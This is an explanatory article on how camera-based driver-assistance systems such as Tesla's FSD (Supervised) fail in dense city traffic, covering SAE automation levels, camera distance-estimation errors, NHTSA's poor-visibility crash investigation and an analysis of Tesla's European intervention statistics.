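# Camera-based driver assistance in dense city traffic: how it fails and how well drivers supervise it

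## What camera-based driver assistance is and what the driver must do

Camera-based driver assistance steers, accelerates, brakes and chooses lanes using pictures from cameras around the car, while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Several carmakers now offer or are preparing versions that work on city streets as well as highways. The best known is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), which Tesla calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and China.

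A short city trip shows how the driver and the system divide the work. The driver enters a destination in the navigation system and presses a scroll wheel on the steering wheel to switch the system on. An icon turns blue, and a blue line on the screen marks the planned path. The car pulls away, stops at a red light, waits for a pedestrian and moves out around a delivery van. It changes lanes without a command from the driver, which regulators call a system-initiated manoeuvre. Then it joins a wide avenue shortly before a left turn and stays in the right-hand lane too long. No warning sounds, but the driver sees that the car will either miss the turn or cut across traffic. She brakes, takes the wheel, drives on to the next junction and switches the system back on, and the car handles the rest of the route.

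This trip is a composite. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which the driver sets a destination, starts the trip and supervises. It also lists late preparation for turns across several lanes as a weakness of Tesla's software.

The driver's braking was an intervention, meaning any act by which the driver corrects the system, whether by steering, braking or pressing the accelerator. It was also a disengagement, because it switched the assistance off. The system can also disengage itself. Many published figures count only disengagements, so they miss corrections that leave the system on. Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* gives four ways to switch the system off: pressing the brake, pushing the gear stalk up on cars that have one, pressing the scroll wheel, or steering manually. Pressing the accelerator is not one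 of them, so a driver who does so to hurry a hesitant car out of a junction has intervened without disengaging the system.

The late lane choice was a silent failure, an error that the system does not detect and so does not warn about. IT之家's *6.4 万元特斯拉 TAD 辅助驾驶面向中国大陆车主分批推送* summarises Tesla's notice to Chinese owners, which cautions that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights or road signs accurately. If the software classifies a red light as green, it will not warn the driver, so the driver has to watch the road rather than wait for an alarm.

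### Who is driving at Level 2

The standard vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The scheme excludes warnings to the driver because they neither automate any of the driving nor change the driver's role.

FSD (Supervised) and its city-street rivals are Level 2 systems, which control steering and speed at the same time while the driver does everything else. The driver's share includes most of what J3016 calls object and event detection and response, such as noticing and responding to a cyclist, a closed lane or an ambulance. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence that the company compiled for European approval, sets out the driver's duties under J3016. The driver must decide when it is appropriate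 to use the system, supervise it and intervene as necessary, and take over the whole driving task immediately whenever the situation demands it. The system must steer, control speed and disengage immediately when the driver asks.

According to SAE's public chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person counts as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, uses the wording "you drive, you monitor" in *Levels of Automation*. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which gave Tesla's system its first European approval, also insists that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible and in control.

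Driverless taxis, such as Waymo's in Austin, Texas, operate at Level 4. In NHTSA's summary, the system at this level is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, and the people inside only ride. If a Level 2 car picks the wrong lane, the driver must catch the mistake. Passengers in a Level 4 taxi have no such duty, so it isn't hazardous for them to sleep. At Level 3, which lies between the two, the car drives under certain conditions, and the person must be available to take over on request.

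The level number reflects "the design intention for the feature", according to J3016 as Tesla quotes it, and the standard expressly states that a higher level does not imply more sophisticated technology. A system that crosses a large city almost without error could still be sold as Level 2 if the company requires supervision, while a slow shuttle on a fixed loop could qualify as Level 4. The levels also describe features rather than whole vehicles, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, so one manufacturer can offer features at different levels, as Mercedes-Benz does with its Level 3 Drive Pilot and its newer Level 2 city system.

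Engineers and journalists often use the label "L2++" for Level 2 systems that can handle a whole city route, though SAE has no such level. Under J3016, watching for hazards and responding to them is part of the driving task, and at Level 2 the human still does that part. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who use the label, write that the car performs 100% of the driving task while the human supervises. That is wrong under J3016, though it fairly conveys how little the driver's hands and feet may have to do.

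### Equipment and systems on sale

Tesla's current system perceives the road with cameras, without radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Eight high-resolution cameras cover the full circle around the car. A computer with a Tesla-designed chip passes their images to an end-to-end network, a neural network that turns images into a driving path without hand-written rules for each situation. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help locate the car. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that the system updates its view of the surroundings about 36 times a second, and that version 14 of the software also uses sound from a microphone, which helps it respond to sirens.

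The driver monitoring system uses another camera, which faces inward, and a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. It estimates whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings. If the driver ignores them for long enough, the system displays a demand to take over immediately and then slows the car to a stop. These warnings respond only to the driver's lapses, so they do not alert an attentive driver when the car has misread the street.

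Most rivals' systems are camera-led, meaning they add other sensors to the cameras. Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, developed with the chip company Nvidia, has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*. The American manufacturer Rivian describes a third-generation platform with eleven cameras, five radars and a forward-facing lidar.

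The places where people can use these systems changed quickly in late 2026. Tesla has the widest reach. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) reports that chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders in December that 1.7 million customers pay for the company's system. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) counts twelve European Union countries that allow it based on a provisional Dutch approval of April 2026. A vote on extending approval to the whole bloc was due on 15 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

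Tesla began to release its city-street functions in China on 4 December. Its dashboard already listed China among the markets for FSD (Supervised), but according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*, owners there had until then been limited to highway functions, apart from a release in February 2025 that Tesla quickly suspended. Domestic competitors, including BYD and several brands backed by Huawei, already offered urban navigation across a range of models.

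Reports conflict on whether Mercedes-Benz's system has already launched outside Germany. Ashby (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* that early access for selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich is due in December 2026 and the German launch in the first half of 2027. UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance in 2027* gives a similar timetable for the United States, with early access in California. But La Rocco wrote in October, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, that the system had already started in China and North America. For Germany and California, the first two reports are safer to rely on because they give dates for specific places. Whether the system has launched in China is less clear. BMW and Ford also hold European approvals for hands-free driving, but Electrek (2026) and other outlets note that these cover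 motorways.

| System | City streets, early December 2026 | Sensors facing the road | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD (Supervised) / Tesla Assisted Driving | United States; twelve EU countries; China, in batches from 4 December | 8 cameras | Tesla, Tesla Mag, The Standard |
| Mercedes-Benz MB.Drive Assist Pro | Early access due in December in Stuttgart, Munich and California; reports of an earlier start in China and North America | 10 cameras, 5 radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors | Fakti.bg, Ashby, UA.News, La Rocco |
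| Rivian, third-generation platform | Planned, as of March 2026 | 11 cameras, 5 radars, 1 lidar | Nebot and Berrio Perez |

The driver's duties can differ between countries even when the product name is the same. American drivers may take their hands off the wheel while FSD (Supervised) is on. RDW allows this in the Netherlands if sensors detect that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are available to take over. Tesla's Chinese notice tells drivers to keep both hands on the wheel at all times, and UA.News reports that Mercedes-Benz will require hands on the wheel in cities. Electrek reports that RDW said the European software also "differs substantially" from the American version. A low error rate in Texas is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate in Amsterdam.

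### Why dense city traffic is harder than a highway

Tesla's dashboard separates highways from city streets using road classes that follow US federal definitions. A highway has limited access, uninterrupted traffic, no pedestrians or cyclists, and usually a median between directions. An "urban collector", the class that includes downtown streets, has slow, mixed traffic in which drivers frequently encounter buses, parking cars and vulnerable road users (people without a car's protection, such as pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists).

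City driving is difficult partly because of the road geometry. Traffic engineers call a place where two paths cross, join or split a conflict point. A highway has few conflict points, mostly at entrances and exits, where vehicles are heading roughly the same way. An ordinary crossroads has many in a small space, with cars turning across oncoming traffic and people walking across each arm. The car has to account for all of these streams at once when timing its move.

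A parked van can also hide a child or cyclist from the driver, and even from cameras that cover every direction, until a second or two before their path meets the car's. Both the system and the driver therefore have to slow down where someone may be hidden. Low speeds leave more time to react and soften any impact, but a pedestrian has no bodywork or airbag and can still be badly hurt in a collision that leaves the people in the car unharmed.

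When two cars meet in a street with room for only one, the drivers negotiate who goes first by hanging back, edging forward or waving. Tesla's software produces some of these signals. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a merge in which the steering wheel starts to turn and the car creeps forward before it commits, which alerts the supervising driver and can also show other road users what the car is about to do. It is unclear whether a cyclist in Rome would interpret that movement as the driver would intend.

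Traffic rules vary by place and sometimes by time of day. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system sometimes obeys a lower speed limit when it does not apply. They expect the system to need adapting to each new country's road layouts, signs, markings and driving culture. In Asianet Newsable's *Tesla FSD Gets Green Light In Finland*, Jukka Juhola of the Finnish transport agency warns that the system may have limitations when snow or dirt covers the cameras, or when traffic becomes "more challenging than usual".

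In North America in 2025, cars with Tesla's current computer covered about 1.9 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) on, of which 63% were on highways, 22% on urban collectors and 4% on small local streets. For Teslas with active safety features that people drove manually, the shares were 46%, 33% and 11%. Drivers thus use the system disproportionately on simpler roads, so an average across all roads is a poor guide to a crowded city centre.

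### Car errors and driver errors

The safety of a Level 2 car depends on how often the car makes dangerous errors and how often the driver catches them. The rate of uncorrected errors is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that the driver misses. In an invented example, a car makes one dangerous error every 100 kilometres and its driver misses one in a hundred, so one error goes uncorrected every 10,000 kilometres. Better software then cuts the errors to one every 1,000 kilometres, but the driver, who has grown used to a car that is nearly always right, now misses one in ten. One error still goes uncorrected every 10,000 kilometres. Worse supervision can therefore cancel out a large improvement in the car.

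Tesla argues on its dashboard that it would be a mistake to judge FSD (Supervised) only by how well it executes manoeuvres, because the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring system also contribute to the collision rates. That is a reasonable way to assess the car and driver together, but a low collision rate cannot show by itself that the car drives well, since attentive drivers may have prevented crashes.

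A driver who faces forward is not necessarily supervising the car. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* that people can look at the road while thinking about something else, especially if they believe the car is handling the situation. A cabin camera can measure where the driver's eyes point much more directly than it can measure whether the driver has understood that the car is in the wrong lane.

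Each available count covers only some of the system's errors. Intervention counts include errors the driver noticed, but also precautionary takeovers when the car might have managed without help. Crash records include errors that the driver did not correct in time to prevent a collision, along with crashes that other people caused. An error that the driver missed and that did no harm, such as rolling through a red light at an empty junction, may not appear in either count.

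## How cameras measure a street and where errors arise

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, and software has to infer from patterns of brightness and colour how far away an object is, how fast it is moving and what it is. Some errors come from flaws in the software. Others arise because the picture lacks the necessary information, which even better software can only guess.

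### From light to a chosen path

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a cyclist 60 metres ahead. Light from the cyclist passes through the camera's lens and lands on a sensor, a grid of pixels. Each pixel gathers light for a short exposure and then outputs a number. The software receives these numbers, in which the cyclist appears as a small patch that differs slightly from the road around it.

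The software must then detect the patch as an object and classify it as a cyclist, a bin or a shadow. These steps can fail separately. A system may detect an object in the lane without classifying it, which leaves little basis for predicting how the object will move. The software must also estimate the cyclist's position, but the patch's location in the picture gives only the direction, not the distance.

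The system compares successive pictures to estimate the cyclist's speed and heading, then predicts where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Scooter riders are harder to predict because they can turn sharply. The system then chooses a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted position, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

Small errors can grow along this chain. If two distance estimates half a second apart are each wrong by one metre, in opposite directions, the calculated speed is wrong by 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h might then appear almost stationary or as fast as a moped. Averaging over many pictures reduces such errors, but it also delays the response when a cyclist brakes.

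### Modular pipelines and end-to-end networks

For more than two decades, most developers wrote separate software for each of these steps. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this modular pipeline as a perception module that locates objects and estimates their speeds, a prediction module that forecasts their movements, and a planning module that uses the results to choose a path. All three modules often use a detailed map.

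Engineers can read what passes from one module to the next. If the car drives towards a cyclist who is missing from the perception module's list of objects, that points to an error in perception. If the cyclist is listed with the right position and speed but the wrong forecast, that points to prediction. If the list and the forecast were both right, the error was in the planner. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that this structure simplifies debugging and lets engineers replace one component without replacing the rest. Its main weakness is that nobody can write rules for every situation that arises in a city.

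An end-to-end network learns the whole chain together. During training, backpropagation compares the network's driving with the desired driving and adjusts values throughout the network to reduce the difference. The network thus develops its own internal description of the street, which may suit driving better than a list that engineers designed. Tesla switched to this approach with version 12 of its software in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code.

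Some driving networks are reportedly trained in two stages. The network first learns to copy good human drivers, which works well for common situations but poorly for rare ones, because the data contain few examples. Developers then use unusual scenes from customers' cars and from simulation, and reward the network for outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions. A car may therefore fail to respond to a clearly visible object because its network had little practice with anything like it.

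Errors in an end-to-end network are harder to locate because the network may have no list of objects to inspect. It represents the cyclist as a pattern across many numerical values, none of which an engineer assigned to cyclists. Engineers can alter the image, for instance by brightening the cyclist, and see whether the chosen path changes. They can also train a second network to extract objects from the internal values. Both methods give indirect evidence about why the car acted as it did.

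The effects of a repair are also harder to contain. Changing one rule in a modular planner affects the situations where that rule applies, but retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, so an update that corrects mistakes at one junction may cause them at another. Software engineers call this a regression. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, the US regulator NHTSA notes that the company's internal documents often use "regressions" as a performance metric, and asks how Tesla defines the term and whether the definition has changed.

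The two designs can overlap. Nebot and Berrio Perez reproduce a diagram of an end-to-end system that has recognisable perception, prediction and planning parts, though developers train them jointly. Tesla's cars also draw surrounding vehicles on the screen, so some part of the software must produce objects that a person can recognise. But the drawing does not show how much the chosen path depends on those objects. In its letter, NHTSA sensibly requests reconstructions of the driver's display and renderings of the planned path as separate items.

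### How many pixels a cyclist covers

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole, through which light travels in straight lines to the sensor. It gives the width of an object in the picture:

**width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance**

A camera's focal length in pixels measures how strongly it magnifies, and equals half the picture's width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. For an assumed camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 50-degree view, it is about 1,370 pixels. A rider half a metre wide at 60 metres then covers 1,370 × 0.5 ÷ 60, or about 11 pixels, roughly the width of a capital letter in the body text of a web page. A camera 2,896 pixels wide with the same view has a focal length of about 3,100 pixels, so the rider covers about 26 pixels.

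A wider view spreads the same pixels over more of the street. If the 1,280-pixel camera had a 120-degree view, the rider would cover only about 3 pixels at 60 metres and 9 at 20 metres. City driving needs wide views to show people approaching from the side, and enough detail to show what is happening further down the street. Several cameras with different lenses can provide both, but the rider may cover far fewer pixels in one camera's picture than in another's.

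The table applies the formula at four distances. Its last column gives the error from judging distance by the road surface, which the next part explains.

| Distance | Rider's width, 1,280-pixel camera | Rider's width, 2,896-pixel camera | Distance error from half a degree of tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 69 pixels | 155 pixels | 0.6 m |
| 20 m | 34 pixels | 78 pixels | 2.5 m |
| 40 m | 17 pixels | 39 pixels | 10 m |
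| 60 m | 11 pixels | 26 pixels | 22 m |

These calculations are for assumed cameras and do not show how far away a real system detects a rider. That distance depends on the light, the background and the network's training, so it has to be measured. NHTSA has asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed. In this request, the agency did not ask for separate figures for small or partly hidden road users, and Tesla can ask it to keep the answers confidential.

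### Inferring distance from a flat picture

The software can also use the pinhole formula to calculate an object's distance from its size in the picture, if it has a good estimate of the object's real size. This works reasonably well for cars, whose widths vary little, but less well for people, whose heights vary more. If the software assumes an adult height of 1.7 metres for a child who is 1.2 metres tall and 30 metres away, it will place the child more than 42 metres away.

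Counting pixels adds another error. When a rider 60 metres away covers only 11 pixels, misjudging the outline by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 5 metres. With the higher-resolution camera, the change is just over 2 metres.

The road surface gives a second estimate that does not require the object's size. The software finds where the tyres or feet touch the ground and measures how far that point lies below the horizon. On a flat road, a point nearer the horizon is further away. At long range, however, a large stretch of road fits into a very small angle, so a slight error in the camera's tilt matters a great deal:

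**distance error ≈ distance² ÷ camera height × pitch error**

Pitch is the car's nose-up or nose-down tilt, measured in radians in the formula. With a camera 1.4 metres above the road, an object 40 metres away and a pitch error of half a degree (0.0087 radians), the distance error is 1,600 ÷ 1.4 × 0.0087, or about 10 metres. An exact calculation gives a measured distance of either 32 or 53 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Braking lowers the nose, which makes objects seem further away than they are unless the software corrects for it.

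Motion sensors can measure how far the car itself has tilted, but they cannot measure the shape of the road ahead. A steady hill causes little trouble because the car tilts with the road, but a change in slope ahead causes errors. If the road is flat under the car and begins to climb at 3% 20 metres ahead, a scooter 40 metres away stands 0.6 metres higher than it would on a flat road, and the flat-road method would place it 70 metres away. With a 10% climb, the scooter's wheels would appear above the horizon the method assumes, and it would give no distance.

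Steep streets therefore require more than a flat-road calculation, but the system can sometimes handle them. *First-hand Reports*, a log by a Tesla owner in Queensland, Australia, describes a March 2026 drive on a steep, narrow, crowded street without lane markings. The owner says FSD (Supervised) passed an oncoming vehicle smoothly and safely. One successful pass doesn't show how large the distance error was, but it suggests that the network had enough information from other sources to cope.

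A camera system can use the car's own motion to estimate distance. As the car moves forward, nearby objects at the side of the road shift across the picture faster than distant ones. If the system has measured how far the car has travelled, it can use this shift to calculate how far away a stationary object is. Objects straight ahead barely shift sideways, so the method is weakest in the direction the car is going. For these objects, the system has to rely on how quickly they grow in the picture.

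As a car approaches an object, the object's image grows very slowly at first. At 50 km/h, a car that processes 36 pictures a second travels about 0.4 metres between pictures. On a 1,280-pixel camera, a stationary rider 60 metres ahead would widen by less than a tenth of a pixel from one picture to the next, and by about 1.5 pixels over half a second. Dividing the rider's width in the picture by its rate of growth gives the time until contact, here a little over four seconds, without assuming the rider's size. But a scooter ahead travelling at the car's speed does not grow in the picture at all, so this method can't distinguish a nearby scooter from a distant one.

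An end-to-end network learns to combine size, position, movement, shadows and familiar street layouts rather than working through these formulas as explicit steps, so it can do better than any one formula. But it is still limited by the information in the images. If two different streets would produce the same pixels, the network can only favour whichever arrangement was more common in its training data.

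### Older and newer Tesla cameras

Tesla has sold cars with quite different cameras and computers under the same product name. Williams, in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*, compares Hardware 3, which Tesla introduced in 2019, with the Hardware 4 equipment in cars built after 2023. Hardware 3 has 1.2-megapixel cameras and 8 gigabytes of memory, while Hardware 4 has 5-megapixel cameras and 16 gigabytes per chip. Memory limits how large a neural network the car can run.

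A camera with four times as many pixels shows less than four times the detail across a rider, because the extra pixels are spread over both the height and the width of the picture. The two cameras assumed above have close to these resolutions, and the newer one shows about 2.3 times as much detail across. A rider would cover 11 pixels at about 136 metres with the newer camera, compared with 60 metres with the older one.

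Few streets in a dense city offer such a long clear view, so the newer camera probably helps most with small or partly hidden objects and with wide-angle views to the side. It does little to reduce errors from tilt, because these come from the assumed angle of the road. With either camera, a pitch error of half a degree produces the same 10-metre error at 40 metres.

Tesla released a reduced version of its software, FSD v14 Lite, for Hardware 3 cars in June 2026. In August, Williams reported on two videos from owners who said they were using version 14.1 Lite. In one, filmed at night, the car did not slow for a fallen tree and the driver braked. The driver said he tried the same spot three more times with the same result. The other video purports to show a car hitting a large log at 32 mph (51 km/h) without stopping. Nobody appears to have independently verified either account.

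Low resolution alone is a poor explanation for the tree. If its branches spanned four metres of road, they would cover about 90 pixels at 60 metres, even with the specifications assumed for the older camera. Darkness may have contributed, or the smaller network may have had too little training on fallen trees. The videos are not enough to distinguish these causes, and neither shows a newer car approaching the same obstacle.

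### Hidden, dim and low-contrast objects

If a parked van hides a child completely, the car's speed determines whether it can stop in time. A car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. If the child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h, however accurate its cameras are.

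Distance is also harder to estimate when an object is partly hidden. A parked car may cover the lower half of a cyclist, so the software cannot find the point where the wheels touch the road. If it also treats the visible half as the whole cyclist, the size method gives twice the true distance. Earlier pictures may help if they show the whole cyclist.

A camera system can miss an object in plain view if the object's brightness and colour resemble the background's. The Queensland log describes two possible cases. In one, in February 2026, the owner was passing under a bridge behind an SUV towing a trailer, and the car's screen showed the SUV but not the trailer. The trailer was mostly grey, like the pavement, and the owner suggests that the bridge's shadow reduced the contrast further. FSD (Supervised) was off, and there is no video.

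In March, with the system on, the car suddenly slowed and drifted slightly as another car stopped in a side road on the left. The owner could not find the other car in the front camera's footage, although the left pillar camera showed it clearly. The owner blamed the shadow of some trees and classified the event as a failure of the front camera to detect a car.

Neither report establishes what the driving software detected. A trailer can be missing from the display and still influence the planned path, and nobody can tell how the car would have behaved behind this one because the owner was driving. In the tree-shadow case, the Tesla slowed down, but it may have responded to the pillar camera's image or to something else. Saved footage can also contain less detail than the sensor's original readings. The second report does show why overlapping cameras are useful, since one view showed the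 car clearly when the other did not.

In the dark, each pixel collects less light, so random variation between pixels makes up more of the picture. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves. A cyclist crossing at 18 km/h travels 10 centimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, enough to blur the rider by a fifth of their width. Headlights help ahead of the car but do little for someone approaching from the side. Still, the Queensland owner reports that the car drove well one dark evening, waiting for a group of young pedestrians and then keeping its distance from one who seemed unsteady.

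When the sun shines into the lens, the glare drives some pixels to their maximum reading, so they cannot record any difference between a bright sky and a bright van. Stray light inside the lens also washes out the surrounding area of the image. A shorter exposure can preserve detail in the bright areas but loses detail in the shadows.

Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates this degradation. The phrase suggests that the network uses sensor readings from before ordinary image processing discards some of the detail. That could recover faint differences in a washed-out picture, but not differences the sensor never recorded, such as when pixels have already reached their maximum. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

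Fog, smoke and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, so contrast falls steeply with distance. In fog that reduces contrast to 5% at 100 metres, about 41% remains at 30 metres and 17% at 60. A cyclist in a black jacket may still stand out at 60 metres, but a grey trailer with only a fifth of full contrast on a clear day would have about 3% of full contrast, which could easily be lost in image noise.

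Rain adds streaks, droplets and reflections from the wet road. Wipers clear the windscreen in front of forward-facing cameras, but not the lenses on the sides or rear. A drop or patch of dirt on a lens is out of focus, so it can blur a broad area of the street. NHTSA's letter cites Tesla's release notes from December 2024, which mention improved camera cleaning and handling of blocked views.

Tesla's main safety statistics cannot show how much bad weather and poor light raise the risk. Tesla acknowledges on its dashboard that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, time of day or lighting. Drivers may switch the system off when visibility gets worse, so a larger share of the driving done with it on would be in clear weather. Tesla also publishes clips of the car driving in rain, snow and low visibility, which show that it can sometimes manage these conditions but not how often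 it fails.

### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

A camera-based system needs to detect when its images have become unreliable so that it can warn the driver in time to take over or slow down. If it misses the problem, the system fails in poor visibility without warning. Tesla introduced software for this, which it calls a degradation detection system, after it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

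NHTSA began investigating this software on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. The preliminary stage covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026, including both older and newer hardware.

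By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. According to NHTSA, in each of these the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

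Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The investigation is better evidence of how the system fails than of how often, because nine crashes are too few to calculate how dangerous it is in fog or glare, especially without the distance driven in those conditions. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

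In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear and that prevent it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead, such as airborne dust or a strong light source. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can handle them. The investigation therefore does not cover every visibility problem in city driving.

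For each condition, the letter requires Tesla to state how long the software takes to recognise the problem after it comes into view, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how long after the warning the system switches off. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each second of delay. Tesla must also list any conditions that the software cannot recognise.

A more sensitive detector would catch more real problems but would also raise more false alarms. Drivers may learn to ignore frequent warnings, and needless braking can surprise the driver behind. NHTSA has therefore asked for counts of correct detections, missed conditions and false alarms, and for details of any changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking. Judging whether an update improved the detector requires counts of both missed conditions and false alarms.

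In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. The agency says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system. It has also asked Tesla to justify public statements such as its claim that the car "can drive in whiteout conditions".

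Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and driver alerts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as ongoing and listed no resulting recall.

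## How often the driver has to intervene

Published counts for FSD (Supervised) range from about one failure every 10 kilometres to one every 3,100. Tesla's test drivers recorded the higher rate on European city routes that the company had chosen for their difficulty. The lower rate comes from North American owners, who drove newer software on highways as well as city streets and counted only safety problems. Most of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the system has improved.

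### Tesla's fixed-route test

The most detailed count of interventions is Study 7 on Tesla's European evidence dashboard. Tesla gave EU governments access to the dashboard in early April 2026 and opened it to the public around the start of September, according to ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026). Between 1 June and 27 November 2025, Tesla-trained safety drivers repeatedly drove one set route in each of six cities with the system on.

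Tesla used its mapping tools to find routes with many difficult places in a short distance, such as multi-lane roundabouts, tram crossings and narrow dike roads. It says it had not trained the software on any of them. The last column below is each route's length multiplied by its number of runs.

| City | Route length | Time per run | Runs | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 56.8 km | 1 h 32 min | 99 | 5,623 km |
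| Barcelona | 34.3 km | 1 h 15 min | 184 | 6,311 km |
| Rome | 30.5 km | 1 h 11 min | 134 | 4,087 km |
| Paris | 38.4 km | 1 h 1 min | 105 | 4,032 km |
| Munich | 34.3 km | 59 min | 57 | 1,955 km |
| Copenhagen | 27.6 km | 55 min | 32 | 883 km |
| All six | | | 611 | 22,892 km |

Before the test, Tesla marked the traffic lights, crosswalks, junctions and other features on each route. Each time the car met one of them counted as one scored interaction. The car passed if it handled the feature safely and legally without a disengagement, and failed if the safety driver had to disengage the system for safety or to avoid breaking a traffic law. The results exclude disengagements elsewhere on the route. They also exclude presses of the accelerator, which leave the system on.

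The interactions in the results table total 233,021, of which 2,267 failed, giving a pass rate of 99.03%. This is consistent with the "99%+" on the dashboard and higher than the 98% success rate that ecomento quotes from Tesla's public announcement.

Tesla also reports a "safety-critical pass rate" of 100% for every type of interaction, and says that no safety-critical event occurred. Its written pass and fail criteria do not explain how such an event differs from an ordinary failure. Under those criteria, a failure can be a takeover that the driver needed to "maintain safe operations", so a car can score 100% and still need its driver for safety. The rate may mean that the drivers always took over before real danger developed, or that Tesla reviewed each takeover and judged that little would have happened without it. It would be good evidence of how the car drives by itself only in the second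 case.

Outsiders can redo the arithmetic but cannot check individual takeovers. Lautier reports in *Le FSD de Tesla éviterait trois accidents sur quatre !* that the regulators who hold the full approval file refuse to publish it, citing commercial secrecy.

### How 99% per interaction becomes several failures per trip

The runs covered 22,892 km and had 2,267 failures, or about one every 10 km. Based on the listed times, that is one every 19 minutes, or 3.7 per run of about 72 minutes. The pass rate looks much better because a city route contains so many scored features. An average run had 381, about ten per kilometre, so a 1% failure rate means nearly four failures per run.

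These are failed items, however, and one takeover can count as several failures. A driver who brakes once at a junction with traffic lights and a crosswalk may cause the junction, the light and the crosswalk all to be marked as failed. Traffic lights are the largest category, with 846 failures. If no takeover counted as a failure at two lights, the drivers took over at least 846 times, or once every 27 km. That is still 1.4 takeovers per run, before adding any outside the scored features.

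The distance is also approximate. Tesla's text gives route lengths of 29 to 55 km, which do not quite match its list of cities. The results may also include runs missing from that list, because they contain more junctions than 611 runs should produce, judging by how many recur on each run. If the real distance were 25% greater, the rate would be one failed item every 12 or 13 km.

How many runs went through without any failure? Tesla does not give that figure in its results, and it is tempting to calculate it from the pass rate. If every interaction had the same small chance of failing, independently of the others, then:

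**chance of a run without a failure = 0.9903³⁸¹ ≈ 0.024**

About 15 of the 611 runs would then have had no takeovers. With the lower limit of 1.4 takeovers per run, the same calculation gives about 150 runs, or 25%.

Neither answer is reliable, because the failures were concentrated in particular places. The car failed 26 of 113 daytime highway exits in one city and none of 507 in the other five, so the pooled failure rate of 4% doesn't describe any of the six cities. The pattern was similar for bus lanes, where the car failed 58 of 291 daytime interactions in one city and hardly any elsewhere. Across all types of interaction, the daytime failure rate ranged from about 0.5% in the three best cities to 1.8% in the worst.

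This clustering matters more to a driver than the average does. Someone whose commute ended at the troublesome exit would have to take over there on nearly one trip in four, while someone in another city might never see the problem. Clustering also makes the narrow confidence intervals Tesla prints beside its pass rates a poor guide to unfamiliar streets. The binomial method used to calculate them treats each interaction as an independent trial, even though 184 of them were drives through the same Barcelona junction.

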